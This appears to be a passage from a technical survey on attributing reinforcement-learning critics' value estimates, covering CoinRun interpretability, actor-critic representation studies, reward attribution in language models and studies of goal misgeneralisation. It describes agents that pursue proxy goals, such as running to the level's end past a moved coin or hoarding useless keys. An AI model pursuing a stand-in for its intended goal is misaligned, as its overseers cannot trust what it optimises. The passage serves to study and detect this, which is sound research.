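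In some tasks, whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted return also matches what the agent does. Beechey and colleagues describe a game with two dice in which the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability 0.5, and if it ends, the agent wins 1 if the dice add up to 10 or more. The best policy is to keep fives and sixes and re-roll everything else.

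With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the value estimate is 0.67, close to the average of 0.66. The 3 gets a share of −0.22 and the 6 gets +0.23. With two ones, each gets −0.15. In every state, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction shares could help an agent choose which features to change. The shares match the agent's behaviour so closely in the dice example because the agent has a separate action for replacing each die. The clue in Mastermind also lowers the predicted return, but the agent cannot change the clue and should use it instead.

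How much a value attribution explains about an agent's actions also depends on whether the agent acts on its value estimates, as a deep Q-network does. In the Tic-Tac-Toe position, V is 0, but the Q-values are 0 for the blocking move and −1 for every other move. An agent that acts on accurate Q-values blocks because of that gap of 1, and an attribution of the gap divides this nonzero amount among the squares. Value estimates can therefore determine the move even though the attribution of V gives zeros, and V is the wrong number to attribute when explaining that move.

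An actor-critic agent has no such direct link, but a value attribution could still be indirect evidence about the actor if the actor and critic have learned to use the same information.

### What the actor and the critic encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share the network that turns the screen into hidden features with agents whose actor and critic have separate networks. They trained the agents using PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with many different levels.

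The researchers then estimated the *mutual information* between the hidden features and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. These are the changes for PPO when the actor and critic had separate networks, compared with a shared one:

| What the hidden features carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
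| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic became better at recognising individual levels and following how a game unfolds, while the actor kept more information about actions. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

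The researchers explain the split with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts one by one and accepts or rejects each. It earns a higher reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The best actor only needs to know whether the current part is defective, while the best critic only needs to know the expected return, which depends on how many parts are left because a perfect agent will judge them all correctly.

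In this example, an agent that saw only the critic's ideal features could not identify the right action, and could do no better than reject everything to avoid ending the episode. A marginal Shapley attribution of such a critic would give no credit to the defect, which alone determines the right action. As in Tic-Tac-Toe, good play makes the value insensitive to the information needed to choose actions.

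The study measured what information the hidden features contain, not how the output layers use it, and it did not compare attributions. But its findings plausibly explain why the critic's and actor's saliency maps differed so much in the Atari experiments of Greydanus and colleagues. They also suggest that attributions for a critic that recognises levels may give large shares to scenery that merely identifies an easy level, even though the actor could largely ignore that scenery.

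The results for the return do not fit a clean division of labour, because the actor's information about the return rose almost as much as the critic's. Separate PPO networks interact only through the advantages that the critic supplies to train the actor, so Garcin and colleagues looked for the cause. The fraction of this information that the actor extracted from the screen did not change significantly, so better extraction does not appear to explain the rise.

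The screens themselves contained more information about the return. The critic's advantages had steered the actor towards situations that helped the critic learn, which generally made the agents perform worse.

So the critic affects behaviour through the experience the agent gathers throughout training. An attribution of the finished critic's estimate for one state does not show that history. To trace it, one could attribute the TD errors that trained the actor.

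### Attributing a language model's reward

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often receive a single reward for a long text, such as 1 for a correct final answer. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reward to the model's internal components using Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), a method that needs no critic. IPG resembles outcome attribution because changing a component changes what the model writes, and so the reward it gets.

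The method treats each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as an action. It has to get round the fact that a verdict of right or wrong has no slope:

1. The expected reward is the sum, over all the texts that the model could write, of each text's probability times its reward. The model's activations affect only the probabilities.
2. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an activation is therefore the average of the reward times the slope of the text's log-probability. The reward itself needs no slope.
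3. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the slope splits into one term per token.
4. Subtracting a typical reward leaves the average unchanged but makes it less noisy. The reward in each term becomes an advantage, A.
5. The method averages these slopes along a straight path from baseline activations h′, usually all zero, to the actual activations h, as integrated gradients does.

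The score of component i adds up the contributions at every token t:

IPGᵢ = Σ (hₜᵢ − h′ₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ E[ A × ∂ log π(aₜ|sₜ) / ∂hₜᵢ ] dα

In theory, the scores sum to the model's expected reward minus its expected reward at the baseline. The experiments only approximate this, because they use ten points on the path and groups of three or five sampled answers. They also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which changes the scale, so the scores can rank components but are not shares of a reward.

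The components are either neurons or features from a sparse autoencoder. In the first test, Li and colleagues set the top-ranked features to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, whereas zeroing random features reduced it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instructions, zeroing the top-ranked features did no more damage than zeroing random ones. This is good evidence that the method finds components on which correct answers depend, although zeroing is the intervention that the scores should predict best, because their baseline is zero.

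The second test multiplied the activations of the top-ranked neurons by a constant factor to see whether accuracy would improve. These are the percentages of correct answers on school-level problems (GSM8K), MATH-500, a hard mathematics contest (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Neurons amplified | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
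| Random | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 82.9 | 64.4 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Chosen by Neuron Shapley | 83.5 | 64.8 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| Chosen by AttnLRP | 83.6 | 64.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Chosen by IPG | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

Neuron Shapley applies Shapley values to neurons, and AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models. These two methods and integrated gradients attributed the probability of the answer's tokens, while IPG attributed whether the answer was correct. Part of IPG's advantage may therefore come from a better target rather than a better way of attributing it.

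The gains are small on the two easier tests, and IPG's lead over random neurons on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30. On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying random neurons gave slightly better results on GPQA than amplifying the neurons IPG chose (27.8% against 27.3%). The version with sparse-autoencoder features came first on all four tests for that model.

Amplifying neurons that IPG had found on MATH-500 also raised Qwen's score on programming problems from 11.6% to 21.3%, compared with 15.2% for the best alternative method. Amplifying the same neurons, without recomputing the attributions, improved a related model that had learned to reason from another model's answers.

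The most direct check compared IPG's ranking with the effects of removing neurons. The researchers switched off random groups of neurons while the model wrote its answers, and used the neurons in the groups that reduced accuracy most as a reference set. About 31% of IPG's top neurons were in this set, against 9% for integrated gradients and 6% for a random choice. More than two thirds of IPG's top neurons were outside the set, though some of this mismatch may come from the set itself, because a group that reduces accuracy can include neurons that make no difference.

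## What value attributions showed about the goal of the CoinRun agent

Researchers have studied both the value estimates and the behavior of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, which makes it a clear case of the gap between what a critic estimates and what an agent does. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers published a detailed analysis of the agent's value estimates. A year later, another group moved the coin that the agent had learned to collect and watched where the agent went.

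### The game and the agent

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end while dodging moving enemies, stationary buzzsaws and chasms with lava at the bottom. A program generates every level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes, but the coin is always at the far end, near a wall.

The 2020 team trained a network on this game with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. The network receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory, so the frame includes two small squares whose shades show the agent's speed. Its last layer outputs the value estimate and the probabilities of nine actions. The actor and critic share all earlier layers.

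The only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin. The value estimate, expressed as a percentage, is therefore the probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If success is certain, an estimate of 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away, and 98% to one about 20 steps away. Anything that shows the end of the level is near should raise the estimate, including the coin and the wall.

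### From a hidden layer to a few kinds of object

The team attributed the value estimate to a hidden layer, using the form of integrated gradients described earlier. Their procedure was:

1. Run the network on a frame and record the activations of the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels at each position.
2. Calculate integrated gradients from all-zero activations to the recorded ones, using ten points along the line.
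3. Repeat this for a few thousand frames, and look for groups of channels that tend to receive credit together.
4. Find the frames where each group is most active, and name the group after whatever those patches of screen have in common.

For step 3 they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by combining a few basic patterns. Attributions can be negative, so they entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Most of the resulting groups consisted of little more than one channel.

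The third layer detected objects such as coins and buzzsaws, and the team found the other layers much harder to interpret. They had also designed the network without connections that skip layers, as the method requires.

A common alternative for step 4 is to generate an artificial image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. Every variation the team tried produced only shapeless clouds of colour, so they used real frames.

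### Coins, enemies and two mistakes

The team then replayed whole episodes with the attributions drawn over the frames, using a different colour for each kind of object. Coins usually had positive attributions, and enemies and buzzsaws had negative ones. The attributions were also very concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of their total magnitude.

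This display helped explain some of the agent's rare failures, which occurred in less than 1% of levels. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

To find mistakes in the estimate itself, the team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They found two cases in which the network responded to an object that was not there:

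- A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the coin feature responded to it. The estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step.
- The agent's own figure, crouching against a mottled background, set off the buzzsaw feature. The estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step.

With the discounting above, the false coin raised the value estimate as much as moving the end of the level about 30 steps closer would have. Neither mistake lasted long enough to change what the agent did. Value attributions are good at explaining jumps like this one, and here they located the patch of screen responsible. The shape mistaken for a coin was next to a wall, a clue that is easy to miss.

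### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

An attribution is only a claim about the network until someone intervenes on it. The team did this by editing the network's weights. If a is the list of channel activations at one position and v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the edit makes the next layer receive

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

which is a with everything along v removed. A second edited network lost the feature for enemies moving left. The team ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded which object ended the failed attempts. They also tested the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

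| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were precise. Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. The smaller rise in failures from enemies moving right probably happened because enemies can turn around.

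The last row shows that removing the feature caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. The network therefore had other ways to detect buzzsaws, but the display revealed only one important detector. Repeating the procedure raised the figure to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered.

The team chose the features by their shares in the value estimate, but removing them also changed how the agent moved, because the actor uses the same hidden layer. So value attribution can identify features that matter for behaviour, at least when actor and critic share a network. But both edits concerned hazards, and the team did not report removing the coin feature, which would have been the edit most relevant to the agent's goal.

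### Shares with the wrong sign

The signs of some attributions made no sense. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive share at one position and a negative share at the position next to it.

The team's best guess was that the cause is correlation between features, and they gave a toy example. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate in every training level, so training doesn't favour either one.

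In the second network, the wall's share of −1 is correct because the network subtracts 1. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent considers walls bad. The sensor and drift gauge from the section on gradients behave in the same way.

Attributions were even stranger in unusual frames. When the agent's own image activated the buzzsaw feature, most of the other features received large positive and negative shares, and much of the credit fell outside the named groups. The team had no good explanation, though one partial reason is that the grouping step weights every frame equally, so a few odd frames have little influence on which groups it finds. This is unfortunate because engineers would most want explanations for the moments when the value estimate behaves oddly.

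### What happens with too few levels

The team also found that the method depends on how the agent was trained. They repeated the training with between 100 and 100,000 different levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature counted as interpretable if it responded consistently to the same objects and its shares in the value estimate made sense. These are averages over the networks and judges:

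| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Each of these networks completed more than 99% of its own training levels. With 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each episode, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects. The judges often disagreed. For one network with 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. They could also sometimes guess the number of levels from the shape of the value curve. The trend is large enough to hold despite these problems.

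The team proposed a *diversity hypothesis* that a network usually develops interpretable features for an aspect of a game when training varies that aspect enough, and rarely does otherwise. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects.

CoinRun's levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the end. If, as the hypothesis holds, networks learn general features only where training is varied, there was no reason to expect this network to learn "coin" separately from "coin at the end".

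### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then ran them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, sometimes running into the coin on the way.

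The researchers also ran the 2020 team's published agent on the altered levels. It behaved the same way and did not go after coins, even though coins had positive attributions in its value estimate.

This failure is now usually called *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specified. Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behaviour. By this definition, "reach the right-hand end" is the CoinRun agent's goal whether or not anything inside the network represents it.

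The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the small difference might come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. A success rate near 60% could look like a weak preference for coins, so coin collection alone is a poor test of the agent's goal.

Changing the training levels largely solves the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end in only about a third as many levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the general case, in which only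 a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from its stand-in. It selects training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own return. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in the levels that distinguish the two goals, so it trains on them more often.

### The critic in the altered levels

Koch and colleagues then asked whether the critic had learned something different from the actor. Perhaps the critic still valued the coin while the actor ran past it.

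When the researchers applied the 2020 team's tools to the altered levels, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution. One feature clearly picked out coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive.

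Tracking the value estimate through a single episode showed the agent's goal more clearly. The estimate may have risen slightly when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall.

The researchers also made plain gradient maps of the value estimate. The end wall had large scores in these maps, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The signs were again hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The researchers therefore used only the sizes of the scores. From the maps alone, they concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

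The researchers tentatively concluded that the critic and the actor had both learned to favour the end of the level over the coin. The conclusion about the critic is less certain than the one about the actor, because the clearest evidence for it is the curve from a single episode.

### What the moved coin leaves unclear

A member of the 2020 team agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several doubts about the finding that the coin had lost its share of the value estimate.

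The published agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version without the squares that show the agent's speed. The agent was therefore in an even less familiar situation than the researchers had realised, since more had changed than the coin's position.

The researchers also used the altered levels both to choose the groups of channels and to calculate the attributions. The coin feature may still have contributed to the value estimate, but too little for the grouping step to select it. Choosing the groups on ordinary levels and calculating the attributions on altered ones would show whether this happened.

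Even a real fall in the coin's share has two possible causes. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers may give the same response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture. The difference matters for fixing the agent, because in the first case the network fails to recognise the coin, and in the second it recognises the coin but makes little use of it.

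He also warned about naming features by their strongest examples. A feature may put only a small weight on coins and still have coins in most of its top examples. One feature in the original display had buzzsaws in every example, but it often responded to platforms when no buzzsaw was visible.

### Why familiar levels could not settle the question

The 2020 team explained the odd signs by noting that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. The same fact limits what any attribution on ordinary levels could show about the agent's goal.

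Suppose a critic's estimate rises by 2 points at the end of the level. Let *coin* and *wall* each be 1 if the object is in view and 0 if not, with neither in view as the baseline. Here are five formulas that give the correct increase in every ordinary level:

| Increase in the estimate | Share of coin | Share of wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin + wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
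| 3 × coin − wall | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 × coin × wall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × min(1, coin + wall) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| wall + coin × wall | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same shares. The third and fourth formulas are the same as the "both needed" and "either suffices" critics. They have the same shares as the first formula, but a coin in the middle of a level is worth 1 point under the first formula, 0 under the third and 2 under the fourth.

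The last formula resembles what the experiments found. The coin has a positive share in ordinary levels, where it adds to the effect of the wall, but it adds nothing when it is moved away from the wall. Both can be true of the same critic, so the 2020 attributions need not have been wrong about the network. However, they don't show that the coin would have a positive share wherever it was placed, or that the agent is pursuing the coin.

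Filling in the last two columns requires running the critic on levels where the coin and the wall are apart. Choosing the baseline, the grouping or the number of points along the path more carefully cannot supply them.

Agents trained on other games have the same problem. Some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes this shortcut as undetectable in the training environment, because the agent reaches the maximum score and picks the right actions.

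*Keys and Chests*, another game from Koch and colleagues, shows a further limit. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

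An accurate critic for the training levels should give a key a positive share, since a key lets the agent open a chest. That share would be the same whether the agent collects keys to open chests or has simply learned to collect keys, because a value function scores means and ends on the same scale.

### Editing the state and reading the critic

The CoinRun case called for separating things that usually occur together. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this with a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gains or loses 0.1 points with each change in its health.

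The agent's input is a list of what occupies each visible square and what the agent carries, not an image. The researchers could therefore change one entry, leave everything else alone, and run the critic again. For each test they wrote down in advance which version of a state a well-informed critic should rate highest, then counted how often this critic agreed:

| What the researchers varied | Expected result | Number of states | Critic agreed |
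|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in view; iron pickaxe carried | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron in view; stone pickaxe carried | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Ripe is higher | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Items carried early or late in the episode, swapped | Late items lower the estimate in both scenes | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% |

An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned this rule. The 95.61% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a critic that had not learned the rule, and only added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, would also rate the state with both highest. The interaction term from the section on Shapley values would distinguish the two cases, because it is zero for a critic that only adds bonuses.

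Carrying more items generally lowers the critic's value estimate, which makes the simple additive critic less likely. If a pickaxe lowers the value of most states but raises it when a diamond is in view, the pickaxe and diamond interact. All the diamond states came from just before the agent collected one, so the result may not hold for a diamond on the far side of the screen.

The test for water is better designed because it compares differences. Water in view should add more to the critic's estimate when the agent is thirsty and in poor health than when it is well supplied, healthy, or both. This held in 82.25% of states, and the equivalent pattern for food held in 83.24%.

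The inventory result also shows that a negative share for an object doesn't mean the agent avoids it. In this critic, items such as pickaxes tend to lower the value, yet at this stage of training the agent made a stone pickaxe in every episode and an iron one in 96.6% of them. The agent gets the reward for making a pickaxe only once, and the value function counts only future reward, so having the pickaxe means that the agent can't earn that reward again.

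Naderi and colleagues also used the critic to help explain why the agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. Once most achievements are complete, the main rewards left are losses and recoveries of health. A loss of 0.1 followed later by a gain of 0.1 adds up to less than zero after discounting, while death in lava carries no penalty. The critic's estimate was negative just before the agent entered the lava in 71.84% of cases, which fits this explanation. This would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also reported how often the estimate was negative at similar moments when the agent stayed out of the lava, since late estimates are all close to zero. An intervention provided more convincing evidence, as agents trained with a penalty of 2 for dying stopped walking into lava, and collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

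The agent was doing what its reward favoured, so this is not goal misgeneralisation. But the critic's value estimates helped to show where the reward was wrong, which is a good example of their use.

### Predicting goals from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied learned goals through behaviour. They used PPO to train 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained some of them on a second target. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts.

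To predict these choices, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object more often. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, even though no agent had trained with two rewarded objects in one maze.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. In a similar test by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem, so colour mattered more in that case. Which feature an agent learns to follow evidently depends on details of the task and the network, so guessing would be unwise.

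Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It assumes that an object's score is the sum of the scores of its features, and that training raises the score of the target object until it reaches some level T. If the target always has the same two features, training fixes only their sum, as with the coin and the wall. In the simplest version of the model, with no earlier training and no confusion between features, the sum is divided by how quickly the network learns each one:

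score of feature i = T × sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s is the *salience* of a feature. Applied to CoinRun as an illustration, with T = 10 and a wall twice as salient as the coin, the wall would get 8 and the coin 2. An agent that had first learned to collect coins away from any wall would start with a coin score of 10. The sum would already be at its target, so the wall would get nothing.

In the experiments, features from the first target kept their value after the second round of training, and a feature that both targets shared held back the learning of new ones. A version of the model that ignored training order predicted the choices almost as well, so order mattered less overall than these cases suggest. The agents were all of one type, with one random seed each, and the study did not look at their critics. But it suggests that an engineer could use what was salient and constant in an agent's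 training to form an expectation of what it will pursue, before making any attribution.

### Reading the policy itself

Other researchers have looked for goals in the part of the agent that chooses the actions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input that leads to an action. The agent had to cross a small grid with lava to reach a goal square. It did so consistently, but the researchers could see from the tree that it had not learned to head for the goal in general. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected. After further training on randomised grids, it solved those too, and its tree was still readable.

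Here the reading came before the test and the test confirmed it, the reverse of what happened with CoinRun. The tree has an advantage over attributions of a critic because it is the agent's entire decision rule. The environment was tiny, though, and an agent that plays from pixels would need a tree far too large for anyone to read.

For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is to find where the policy represents its target and change that representation. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent for the maze game Heist, in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, before reaching a gem. With all the barriers removed, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. The researchers also found the network's encoding of its target surprisingly easy to redirect.
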